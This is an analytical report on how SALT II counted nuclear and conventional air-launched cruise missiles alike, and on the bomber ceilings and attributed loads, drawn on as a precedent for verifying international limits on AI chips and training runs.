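# SALT II's counting rules for cruise missiles as a precedent for verifying limits on AI compute and capability

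## What SALT II limited and what an AI agreement would have to count

SALT II was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their long-range nuclear forces. The name comes from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in November 1972. President Jimmy Carter and General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both broadly kept to its terms until 1986.

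SALT II covered, among other weapons, the air-launched cruise missile (ALCM), a pilotless, guided, winged weapon released from an aircraft. ALCMs can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the treaty counted every heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles capable of flying more than 600 kilometres, whatever their warheads. (A heavy bomber was a type of aircraft that the treaty counted as a strategic weapon, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95.) That choice bears on proposals to limit advanced AI by international agreement, because the chips that run AI can serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and a foreign government cannot tell which from outside.

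### The treaty

The agreement had three parts, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) treaty history. The main treaty, due to run through 1985, set ceilings on heavy bombers and ballistic missile launchers. A protocol, due to lapse at the end of 1981, banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, which postponed the argument over them. A joint statement of principles set an agenda for a third round of talks. Air-launched cruise missiles were therefore the only long-range cruise missiles under a numerical ceiling in the main treaty, which limited them through the bombers that carried them.

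SALT II counted launchers and bombers because each side could verify them without inspectors on the other's territory, which the treaty did not provide for. Each government relied on its national technical means (its own satellites, radars and other sensors) and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. The two sides also exchanged figures for their forces, but the United States did not depend on the Soviet figures to check compliance. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a bomber on a runway, but not the warhead inside. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a proposal for tracking warheads directly, argues that past verification systems suited large objects such as missiles and bombers, and that the tools of the day shaped many treaties as much as political will did. SALT II fits that description well. Where satellites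 fell short, the negotiators used counting rules, which are agreed conventions for what goes into a treaty total, whatever the item carries or does.

SALT II was signed but never ratified. Carter sent it to the Senate four days after signing it, then asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to put off debate because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from defeating its purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States did so in 1981, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. From then on, the limits rested only on each government's political promise to observe them as long as the other did.

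Both countries appear to have broadly honoured SALT II's terms until 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) states this without the qualifier, but in January 1984 each side accused the other of violations. The Americans complained, among other things, that Soviet engineers were encrypting the radio data from missile tests. In May 1986 Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be guided by the SALT limits. The United States first exceeded them on 28 November 1986, after deciding to keep fitting B-52s with ALCMs past the permitted number. (NTI lists the breach under 1985, but the sequence of events puts it in 1986.) The Soviet Union replied that it would keep to the limits for the time being. The treaty had no procedure for dealing with violations, so the record is better evidence that two rivals found restraint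 worthwhile for some years than that the rules would have stopped a country determined to cheat.

### The missile

Cruise missiles date from the Second World War, and ballistic missiles displaced them as long-range nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. American work on small engines and guidance in the early 1970s brought them back. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, described three versions then in advanced development, for launch from aircraft, submarines and the ground, all with the same engine and guidance system. The submarine version was about 20 feet long and 21 inches across, to fit a torpedo tube. On radar it looked about as large as a seagull. It flew below 200 feet at about 530 miles an hour, and had covered more than 2,000 miles in tests.

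The cruise missile found its way by comparing the ground with a map. Satellites had already surveyed strips of terrain along the route, and the missile's computer stored each strip as a grid of average heights. As the missile crossed a strip, a radar altimeter measured the ground below, the computer matched the readings to the grid, and the missile corrected its course. Huisken gave an expected accuracy of 100 to 300 feet.

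A cruise missile's wings, engine and guidance can deliver either a nuclear or a conventional warhead of a given size and weight. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) uses the term "dual-use delivery systems" for weapons that can carry either and for which both kinds of warhead exist. "Dual-capable" is more exact, since it covers any equipment able to serve both a restricted and a permitted purpose. The American missiles under development in the 1970s were nuclear weapons first, but improving accuracy made conventional versions attractive too, and the American and Soviet governments disputed whether those should count.

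In a preface to Huisken, the series editor Robert O'Neill described a difficulty that applies well beyond missiles. An observer cannot reliably determine a cruise missile's range or warhead from its external appearance, its test flights or the platform that carries it. Ballistic missiles had posed a milder problem, because a Soviet silo plainly held a nuclear weapon and the open question was how many warheads it carried. With a cruise missile, an observer could be unsure whether the weapon was nuclear.

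### Chips, training runs and models

In AI policy, "compute" can mean the chips that train and run AI models or the amount of calculation those chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the word in the first sense. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips working together for months. These chips sit in data centres, buildings that provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips.

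The chips do two sorts of work. Training produces a model or changes an existing one, by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast quantity of data. Inference runs a finished model, as when it answers a question or writes a program. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation. The total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running × share of full speed achieved

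Ten thousand chips running for 100 days at 40% of full speed would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP if each were capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Twice as many chips would do the same work in 50 days. Since chips vary in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance.

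Purpose appears nowhere in the formula. The same total comes out whether the model learns to read X-rays or to pick targets. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, gives several cases of this: computers set aside for climate modelling can run simulations for war planning, a model that helps doctors with diagnosis can be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield, and one built for customer support can turn to intelligence analysis. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, push the point further. One model, they observe, can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein in a single day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (By the authors' own account, an AI model largely wrote that part of their article from ideas worked out in conversation with it.)

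*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines three verification tasks, and each implies that an AI agreement would count something different. Finding out where the chips are implies counting hardware, which is the easiest of the three to observe but the least directly related to the danger. Checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run implies counting the computation used in a single job. Confirming that the reported results of capability evaluations are genuine makes sense only if the agreement limits what a model can do. Developers or outside testers often run these evaluations with the model's safeguards removed.

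### Seeing the carrier and not the payload

With both cruise missiles and AI, the danger lies in the payload or the use, but an outsider sees only the carrier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes the visible part of a large AI chip cluster as an industrial installation that consumes power and needs cooling and networking. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, usage records, network traffic and details of the job. A rival would learn from the same data how fast the state could mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The Cold War powers faced a similar choice when they settled for counting from orbit, since inspectors close enough to identify a warhead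 might also have learned much about the bomber and its base.

Data centres differ from cruise missiles in important ways. Counting conventional cruise missiles along with nuclear ones limits an air force's military options, while a rule that counted every large data centre would also affect hospitals, banks and software firms. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI. Software can also be changed much faster than a missile's warhead. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that if the forbidden capability lies in software, a state could update the software after the inspectors left.

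Hickey arranges these differences along two scales from earlier arms control research. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both sectors, and hence how much an inspection would reveal. AI models are among the hardest technologies to monitor because their civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and they are deeply integrated in both sectors. Hickey finds compute more promising to limit than data or algorithms, the other ingredients of a model. The climate and war-planning example comes from the same paper.

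### Earlier comparisons with nuclear arms control

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was the first close study of nuclear verification as a guide to AI. Baker reviewed three families of agreements: those that stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. The strongest verification system in each family had no known major failures, but weaker predecessors did. In Iraq, for example, international inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that the government had declared, and Iraq still came close to building a weapon.

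From this record Baker concludes that, with two preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training could be reduced to a size that nuclear arms control has managed. The first is a way of checking AI chips that protects secrets, resists tampering and does not cost too much. The second is an early, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the will. Baker also acknowledges that states currently care less about AI security and may tolerate less intrusion for its sake. Applying the conclusion to SALT II requires further caution, because the arms limitation treaties with the best record in Baker's study all used on-site inspections, which SALT II lacked.

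Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the non-proliferation system a common reference point for researchers studying controls on chips. Researchers who draw on arms control treaties tend to choose ones later than SALT II. Hickey uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it is instructive to learn why a nuclear rule would fail for AI.

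Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to apply "count-and-cap" verification to a general-purpose technology, and say that computing time, models and talent do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. Yet they also want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, including those already in circulation, and that policy too depends on knowing where the chips are. Their political objection, that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, is stronger. Daley is more sympathetic but calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting rough equality, but a state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning an AI race has no such reason to hold back.

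Lamberth and Scharre come closest to treating SALT II as a precedent, in a short passage on drones. They suggest that states worried about swarms of small attack drones could ban all armed small drones, since a ban on only the "smart" ones would be difficult to check. They cite as precedent Cold War treaties that limited whole classes of missiles when the real concern was the nuclear payload, and they name SALT II among them in a footnote. They do not explain its counting rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, mentions the SALT talks in its notes and includes the old promise not to interfere with national technical means. Baker covers the first SALT agreement but not the second.

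No published work appears to have applied SALT II's cruise missile counting rules to AI. The comparison is this report's own, based on the treaty's terms, and Baker's cautious optimism about verification in general does not amount to support for it.

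## Why SALT II counted nuclear and conventional cruise missiles alike

In August 1977 the American government decided that SALT II should limit only nuclear-armed cruise missiles, but the treaty Carter signed less than two years later limited conventional ones too. According to declassified papers from his administration, the main reason for the change was verification, though Carter also hoped that the concession would speed up an agreement.

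### The American position in 1977

The Special Coordination Committee, a cabinet-level group that prepared SALT decisions for Carter, discussed the definition of a cruise missile in July 1977. It decided to propose nothing yet on "armed versus nuclear-armed" missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. It met again in August but could not agree. The Defense Department wanted the definition to cover only nuclear-armed missiles. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), whose director led the American negotiating team, wanted it to cover every armed missile. Carter sided with Defense in *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*, but said the United States could later accept the broader definition in return for "appropriate Soviet accommodation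 on the issue of verification".

The armed services had recent reasons to protect the cruise missile. On 30 June Carter had cancelled the B-1, the bomber the Air Force wanted to replace its ageing B-52s, partly because cruise missiles fired from a distance seemed to make it less necessary. According to Rearden and Foulks's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1977-1980*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed any limits on bombers carrying air-launched cruise missiles. The Chiefs also warned in July that the temporary protocol could set precedents for lasting restrictions.

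The nuclear-only position began to soften within weeks. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent the delegation new instructions in October 1977 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. The instructions allowed the negotiators to accept limits on any "weapons delivery vehicle" that fitted the description of a cruise missile, a phrase that did not mention warheads. The negotiators had to reserve the right to propose different rules in later talks for conventional missiles on ships, on land and on aircraft other than heavy bombers. Carter approved the instructions, but his comment, "Define cruise missile (atomic warhead)," favored the nuclear-only position.

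Brzezinski's memorandum to Carter of 29 September 1978 describes the hybrid rule that had resulted by then. The protocol's limits would cover both nuclear and conventional missiles while it lasted. After it expired, the ban on long-range ALCMs aboard aircraft other than heavy bombers would apply only to nuclear-armed missiles, unless later negotiations changed this. The practical dispute had therefore narrowed to smaller aircraft. The B-52s mattered less, presumably because the United States planned to arm them with nuclear ALCMs and would have to count the bombers anyway.

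### The arguments of September 1978

The definition came up for decision again at the end of September 1978, along with a dispute over how to measure range. The Soviet negotiators wanted to measure how far a missile could fly before its fuel ran out. The Americans wanted to measure the straight-line distance to the farthest target it could hit, which is shorter because a cruise missile may take a winding route. A missile with fuel for as much as 1,320 kilometres could therefore fall under the 600-kilometre threshold by the American method but count as long-range by the Soviet one. In a memorandum that month, Brzezinski told Carter that the United States did not intend to deploy any air-launched cruise missiles in that 600-to-1,320-kilometre band before 1985, but might want to test conventional ones.

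The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept the Soviet way of measuring range only if the Soviet side accepted the American position on warheads. Otherwise, they argued, the treaty would cover several conventional weapons already under development: an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, a pilotless "radar harassment vehicle", and a "returnable" cruise missile for attacking airfields. A joint project with West Germany for a conventional weapon was also at risk. They thought restrictions on conventional weapons had "no place in SALT" and would cause political trouble at home and with allies.

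State and ACDA replied that the Soviet side had just made a large concession by dropping any upper limit on the range of ALCMs. American bombers could now fire from well outside Soviet air defences, and Washington would endanger that gain by attaching new conditions. They also argued that nobody could verify a nuclear-only rule, and that it would allow the Soviet Union to put "alleged" conventional missiles on the Backfire.

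The treaty did not count the Backfire (Tupolev-22M), a Soviet medium-range bomber. The Soviet government was willing to promise not to give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States and not to increase its production rate. The Americans put that rate at 30 a year, enough for nearly 200 more aircraft between the treaty's signing and its expiry at the end of 1985. A long-range cruise missile would extend each bomber's reach by the missile's range.

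Under a nuclear-only rule, the Soviet air force could have fitted such missiles to its Backfires and declared them conventional, and satellite photographs would have given Washington no evidence to dispute the declaration. Under a rule covering all armed missiles, a photograph of a missile under a wing would be enough to show that the missile counted, provided that analysts could establish its range. The broader definition thus removed the uncertainty about warheads but left the uncertainty about range, both of which O'Neill described in his preface to Huisken.

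A disclosure in February 1979 made the danger look real. Huisken reports that American officials revealed the Soviet Union had been testing an ALCM from a Backfire over about 750 miles, roughly twice the treaty's threshold. There was no evidence that the missile matched the American one in range, accuracy or low-level flight. It is unclear whether State and ACDA knew of such tests when they made their argument. The Chiefs' position was awkward because they wanted every Backfire to count towards the treaty's ceiling, yet the definition they defended would have let the Soviet Union arm the aircraft with long-range missiles outside that ceiling.

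None of the arguments the memorandum gives for Defense and the Chiefs explains how the United States would have checked a nuclear-only rule. Brzezinski's staff supported their position anyway. Brzezinski himself suggested leaving the final settlement of both definitions to SALT III. Until then, each side would respect the other's range definition when deploying missiles. Carter wrote beside part of this plan that it was interesting but that he doubted the Soviet Union would accept it.

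### The concession and the Geneva talks of December 1978

By December Carter had decided to give way on the cruise missile definition. In *Letter From President Carter to Secretary of State Vance*, he listed it among several points on which the United States would be flexible in order to finish the treaty quickly and satisfy American concerns on other matters. One of these was the encryption of radio data from missile tests, an issue Carter treated as essential to verification. In August 1977 he had allowed for a similar exchange, a broader definition in return for Soviet help on verification. He also had a more direct motive. In a January 1979 memorandum, Brzezinski reminded Carter that he had decided to keep long-range conventional ALCMs off aircraft other than heavy bombers principally to close a "verification loophole."

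On 22 December 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported steady progress in his Geneva talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko (Vance, 1978, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*). Gromyko confirmed that the limits on ground- and sea-launched missiles would end with the protocol, and he raised a new question about unarmed missiles. The Soviet concern seemed modest at that stage. The Soviet delegates wanted to cover unarmed versions of missiles that normally carried weapons, such as a Tomahawk fitted out for reconnaissance, and said they did not propose to treat every pilotless aircraft as a cruise missile.

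The next morning Gromyko asked for much more. He wanted all unarmed cruise missiles to count, except for an agreed number. He also complained that the Americans had not said how many cruise missiles they used for "peaceful purposes". Vance (1978) called the original inquiry a "somewhat casual request" in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. In side conversations, the Soviet delegates said they were worried about ground- and sea-launched missiles as well as air-launched ones. Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

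Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* blamed the breakdown mainly on two other disputes, over cruise missiles with several warheads and the protocol's end date. It gave two theories about the motive, Soviet anger at Carter's opening to China and a habit of bargaining hardest at the last moment, and said both might be partly right.

The United States formally conceded the point on 2 February 1979. According to the Office of the Historian's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership*, the treaty's limits on air-launched cruise missiles would cover both conventional and nuclear missiles, on heavy bombers and other aircraft.

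### The wording of Article II(8)

Article II(8) of the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines cruise missiles as "unmanned, self-propelled, guided, weapon-delivery vehicles" that rely on aerodynamic lift for most of their flight and that a country has tested from, or deployed on, aircraft. The term "weapon-delivery vehicles" covers both nuclear and conventional missiles.

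Each part of the definition excludes something. "Unmanned" excludes piloted aircraft, "self-propelled" excludes glide bombs, and the reference to aerodynamic lift excludes ballistic missiles, which coast for most of their flight. "Weapon-delivery" excludes craft that carry only cameras, decoy equipment or nothing at all. It covers both nuclear and high-explosive warheads, since both are weapons, so the negotiators didn't need to add "nuclear or conventional". The Americans would have had to add "nuclear" to limit the definition to nuclear-armed missiles, as they originally wanted.

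Other provisions applied this definition to aircraft. Article VIII barred both countries from testing long-range cruise missiles from aircraft other than bombers, and from converting those aircraft to carry them. Article II(3) classed any type of bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles as a heavy bomber, which counted toward the treaty's limits. A Backfire equipped for these missiles would therefore have counted even if its crews had never handled a nuclear weapon.

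### Unarmed pilotless aircraft

The definition now counted armed craft but not unarmed ones, a difference that was also hard to see from outside. Gromyko worried that the United States could build an airframe identical to a cruise missile, describe it as a reconnaissance drone, and fit a warhead later. The Americans had a similar worry about the Backfire bomber.

In January 1979 the Soviet leadership proposed treating unarmed pilotless craft as armed, with a limit of 250. Officials from State, Defense and Brzezinski's staff advised Carter to refuse. The United States already had more than 150 such craft in storage and planned to develop 3,300 radar harassment vehicles, which the limit might also have covered. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, suspected that the Soviet Union preferred a quota to a rule about appearance because it was itself planning drones indistinguishable from cruise missiles.

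In February the United States answered by proposing to require a visible difference between the two classes and to ban the conversion of either into the other, though its own officials had privately called the ban "somewhat cosmetic". The final text followed this approach. An unarmed craft fell outside the definition only if observers could distinguish it from a cruise missile by its external design. If either country had tested or deployed one craft of a type to deliver weapons, every craft of that type counted as a weapon carrier. The ban on conversion applied in both directions to cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Both governments also stated that they had no plans to fly unarmed craft of that range from aircraft during the treaty's term, except for target drones, and promised notice well in advance if this changed.

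A ban on conversion is difficult to check because a payload can be changed inside a hangar. The statement about plans therefore probably did much to make the exemption for unarmed craft tolerable. Neither side expected to use the exemption for long-range air-launched craft, which mattered most to the main treaty.

### How the negotiators confined the definition to aircraft

After agreeing to count conventional ALCMs, the United States tried to keep the rule from extending to conventional ground- and sea-launched missiles, so that it could still argue in later talks that these should be exempt. The Joint Chiefs had objected to the broad definition mainly because they thought it would set a precedent for these other missiles, and Carter had assured them that he would not accept such a precedent.

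SALT II defined cruise missiles twice. Article II(8) of the treaty covers those tested from or deployed on aircraft, as well as the seabed-based cruise missiles that another article banned. The protocol defines those on sea-based or land-based launchers in almost the same words. Both definitions include missiles with conventional warheads, but the protocol's version would lapse with the protocol. In his telegram of 22 December, Vance said the aim of writing a definition specifically for air-launched missiles was to forestall the argument that it applied automatically to any future limits on sea-based or land-based ones.

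In January the Soviet leadership asked for a single definition covering all three kinds of missile. According to his aide Leslie Gelb, Vance was inclined to agree, partly because this might make it easier to reject the Soviet demand about unarmed craft. Brzezinski argued in his memorandum that a single definition would create a "strong presumption" that later agreements should limit conventional ground- and sea-launched missiles. He added that it would not help verification, since two separate definitions would close the Backfire loophole equally well. Carter's government kept two definitions, and in its message of 2 February it described the concession as "without prejudice" to the treatment of conventional missiles in any future agreement. The agreed statements attached to Article II(8) do not repeat this reservation, so within the article only the reference to aircraft preserves it.

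The Soviet side wanted to ban cruise missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Carter's advisers suggested limiting the ban to nuclear missiles, which would protect future conventional weapons and establish the "useful precedent" of treating the two kinds differently. But Article IX of the treaty prohibits such missiles on aircraft if their range exceeds 600 kilometres, and it makes no exception for conventional warheads.

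Allied governments doubted that drafting of this sort would hold. *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank hostile to the treaty, reports that European leaders feared temporary limits would gain legitimacy with time and that the Soviet Union would make their extension a condition of further talks. They also worried about the treaty's ban on circumventing its terms through other states, which the Soviet side reportedly read as forbidding the transfer of cruise missile technology to allies. In his briefing for Carter's November 1978 meeting with the Joint Chiefs, Brzezinski recommended telling them that the provision did not necessarily restrict such transfers.

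SALT II is therefore weak support for a general principle that arms agreements should count all dual-capable equipment. The United States accepted the rule for one kind of launch platform and told the Soviet Union that it did not settle any other case. The treaty is more useful as an example, both of the counting rule and of the care taken to limit it. Governments negotiating over AI could agree to count every large data centre, whatever its work, and write the definition so that it did not commit them to a similar rule for smaller clusters or for models. The European reaction suggests that other countries would still expect the first rule to be extended.

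### Was there another way to close the loophole?

A rule that depended on opening missiles would have required on-site inspectors, which the Soviet Union had always rejected, as the Heritage Foundation noted at the time. Even an inspector who found a conventional warhead could not have ruled out a later swap for a nuclear one unless someone sealed the missile or kept watching it.

Without inspectors, the negotiators could have required conventional missiles to look different from nuclear ones. Both delegations knew the idea, because SALT II used visible differences to identify unarmed craft and shorter-range cruise missiles. But a fin or a bulge only shows which version the factory built. It does not stop anyone from putting a nuclear warhead of similar size and weight into the conventional version. The negotiators accepted that weakness for unarmed craft, where the stakes were low. The stakes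 were higher for conventional missiles, because the United States was developing several and the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to label nuclear missiles as conventional. START I, the successor treaty of 1991, did try to distinguish the two kinds of missile.

A narrower fix was also possible in principle. State and ACDA were worried about a loophole for the Backfire, so the treaty could have limited nuclear-armed missiles in general and banned long-range missiles of every kind from that one aircraft. Satellites could have checked such a ban about as well as they could check the broad definition. John Lehman, a critic quoted by the Heritage Foundation, objected to the Soviet assurances on the Backfire because "it is impossible to verify limitations of intent", but this objection does not apply to a ban on fitting certain missiles, which limits equipment. The September 1978 memoranda do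 not list this option. It would have left the same loophole open for other Soviet aircraft, and Moscow would probably have demanded a matching ban on some American aircraft.

Other rules were possible, but of the two that reached Carter's desk, counting every cruise missile was the easier to verify by satellite, and the Soviet Union also wanted it. Similar reasoning applies fairly well to AI. If an agreement limited only "military" training runs, and foreign monitors could see a data centre but not the job running on it, a government could label its military runs civilian, just as the Soviet air force could have flown nuclear missiles on Backfires and called them conventional. Counting all training runs would close that loophole too, but it would place the burden already mentioned on civilian users.

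### What the rule cost each side

The rule had little immediate effect on the United States. The missiles that the Defense Department was protecting were still in development, and Brzezinski had told Carter that there were no plans to deploy ALCMs in the disputed range band before 1985. But the rule limited American options. Fighters and other aircraft that were not bombers could not carry a long-range conventional missile or be used to test one. Any bomber equipped for such missiles would count toward the American limit on strategic weapons, even if it was meant for attacks on airfields in a conventional war.

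SALT II did not bind NATO's European members, but the Heritage Foundation reports a worry that a rule reserving long-range ALCMs for heavy bombers would keep those missiles from them, since they had no heavy bombers as the treaty defined them. Brzezinski described the allies as "extremely neuralgic" about limits on cruise missiles.

The Soviet Union gave up the chance to arm the Backfire with long-range missiles outside the count, and in return it restrained a technology in which the United States claimed a ten-year lead. Huisken gives American estimates of what a full defence against cruise missiles would require: about $30 billion for anti-aircraft missile batteries, $5 billion to $10 billion for radar aircraft and at least $25 billion for fighters, or roughly $6 billion to $7 billion a year over a decade. He thought these sums overstated the extra burden, since the Soviet Union was improving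 its air defences anyway. Even so, they suggest a Soviet motive for counting both kinds of missile that was unrelated to treaty monitoring. Soviet radar crews would have been no better able than American satellites to tell which approaching missiles were nuclear, so they would have had to try to stop them all.

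## How bombers and their missiles were added up

SALT II counted bombers that carried air-launched cruise missiles in the same totals as ballistic missiles, and separately limited the average number of cruise missiles per bomber. It set no fixed limit on the total number of these cruise missiles. In practice, the limit on bombers was the one that mattered, and the United States exceeded it by one B-52 in November 1986.

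### The ceilings

The treaty's main total covered launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), plus heavy bombers. A launcher was usually a silo or a submarine's missile tube. Article III, in the American Presidency Project's text, allowed each country a combined 2,400 launchers and bombers when the treaty entered into force and 2,250 from 1 January 1981, with a year to dismantle the surplus. Each government could choose its own mix.

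Article V set tighter limits inside that total. Many ballistic missiles carried MIRVs, which are several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target. A country could have no more than 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs, and no more than 1,200 for MIRVed missiles on land and at sea together. Its MIRVed missile launchers and its heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles could not exceed 1,320. If I stands for MIRVed ICBM launchers, S for MIRVed SLBM launchers and B for ALCM bombers, the rules were:

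I ≤ 820

I + S ≤ 1,200

I + S + B ≤ 1,320

One weapon could count toward several ceilings. The silo of an American Minuteman III, a MIRVed ICBM, counted toward all of them. A B-52 armed only with bombs counted toward the 2,250 ceiling. Fitting it for ALCMs made it count toward the 1,320 ceiling as well, but did not add to the larger total, which already included it.

The treaty had stricter rules for ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, though neither country had any. Each missile counted separately, and a bomber was assumed to carry the largest number that any bomber of its type was equipped for. The bomber did not count unless it also carried another counted weapon. A bomber with ten ballistic missiles would therefore have counted as ten, while a bomber with 20 cruise missiles counted as one. The difference makes some sense because cruise missiles are much slower. Huisken estimated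 that air-launched cruise missiles would reach their targets five to ten hours after an order to attack, which made them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

### The 120 free bombers

The gap between 1,200 and 1,320 left 120 places that only ALCM bombers could fill. A country with 1,200 MIRVed missiles could convert 120 bombers to carry ALCMs without retiring any launchers. Converting a 121st would bring its total to 1,321, so it would have to retire a MIRVed missile launcher. The exchange worked in only one direction, because a country with no ALCM bombers still could not have more than 1,200 MIRVed missiles.

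The figure of 120 applied only to a country at its missile limit. In general, a country could convert 1,320 bombers minus its number of MIRVed missiles without retiring anything, so one with 1,100 such missiles could convert 220. A country at the missile limit had to retire a missile to convert a 121st bomber, but it could still gain warheads. A Minuteman III carried three, and the B-52 that replaced it could carry 20 cruise missiles with one warhead each, although they would arrive hours later.

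The 1,320 limit came before the idea of counting bombers under it. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on limits of 2,400 strategic weapons and 1,320 MIRVed systems at Vladivostok in November 1974, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. In January 1976, the Soviet government proposed counting an aircraft with ALCMs as a MIRVed system. It repeated the proposal in a 1977 message, now in the University of Maryland's digital archive, and also called for a ban on all ALCMs with a range above 2,500 kilometres.

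The Carter administration at first refused to count the bombers as MIRVed systems. In May 1977 it proposed a separate allowance of 250 aircraft, and Vance was still asking for 250 that September. The two sides settled on 120, which Huisken describes as roughly an even split between the American figure and the Soviet preference for none. He also thought the new counting rules "virtually assured" that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers and eventually arm them with long-range cruise missiles, since it could not use the extra places for anything else.

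### The room left in November 1978

To apply the ceilings, the governments needed agreed starting figures. For years the Soviet negotiators had refused to supply numbers for their own forces or even to confirm the American estimates. They changed their position around mid-1978, and the treaty came with an agreed data base for 1 November of that year, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduced. The data base totals its categories as the treaty required.

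| What counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missile launchers and ALCM bombers | 1,320 | 1,046 | 704 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| MIRVed ICBM launchers | 820 | 550 | 576 |

The American figure of 1,046 consisted of 550 MIRVed ICBM launchers and 496 MIRVed SLBM launchers, with no ALCM bombers yet. The United States could therefore have added 154 MIRVed missiles before reaching the limit of 1,200, or converted 274 of its 574 heavy bombers to carry ALCMs before reaching the limit of 1,320. It could not do both in full, because MIRVed missiles also counted toward the 1,320.

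The Soviet Union had 616 places free under the 1,320 ceiling, so it could have fitted all 156 of its heavy bombers with ALCMs and still had 460 places left. However, its overall total was 104 weapons above the initial limit and 254 above the later one. The United States was 34 above the later limit.

In December 1978, by contrast, Time reported that the United States deployed about 2,150 strategic weapons and could add more under the treaty. The figures probably differ largely because they included different weapons. Article VI counted weapons in storage, in reserve and under repair as well as those in service, so a mothballed B-52 counted toward the limit until the United States dismantled it or removed it from the count by an agreed procedure.

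The two governments updated their figures when they signed the treaty on 18 June 1979. The United States then had three ALCM bombers, which brought its total counted toward the 1,320 ceiling to 1,049. The Soviet total had risen by 48 MIRVed launchers, to 752.

### The load attributed to each bomber

Counting bombers alone would have let each country put as many cruise missiles as possible on every aircraft. Article IV(14) therefore limited the long-range cruise missiles deployed on a country's ALCM bombers at any one time to an average of 28 per bomber. One aircraft could carry more than 28 if others carried fewer.

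Satellites could not establish how many missiles each bomber had on board on a given day. The negotiators dealt with this through an attributed load, the number of missiles that a bomber was deemed to carry. An agreed statement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979) sets it at the maximum for which any bomber of that type was equipped for one mission. If the United States equipped one ALCM-carrying B-52 for 20 missiles and the rest for 12, all of them would count as carrying 20. An empty one would count as 20 too. (This applied only to aircraft that visible features or the type rules identified as ALCM carriers.)

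Written out for a fleet of several types, where n is the number of bombers of a type and L the attributed load of that type, the rule was:

n₁L₁ + n₂L₂ + ... ≤ 28 × (n₁ + n₂ + ...)

Counting each bomber at an attributed load made day-to-day monitoring unnecessary, and a rule for AI could similarly count a data centre as holding the most chips it was equipped to hold. The disadvantage was that a country's total did not fall if its bombers flew with fewer missiles than they could carry. In the later START negotiations, the two governments disagreed about what number to attribute to each bomber. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Americans proposed a flat ten missiles per bomber, while the Soviet side preferred the number that bombers were actually equipped to carry.

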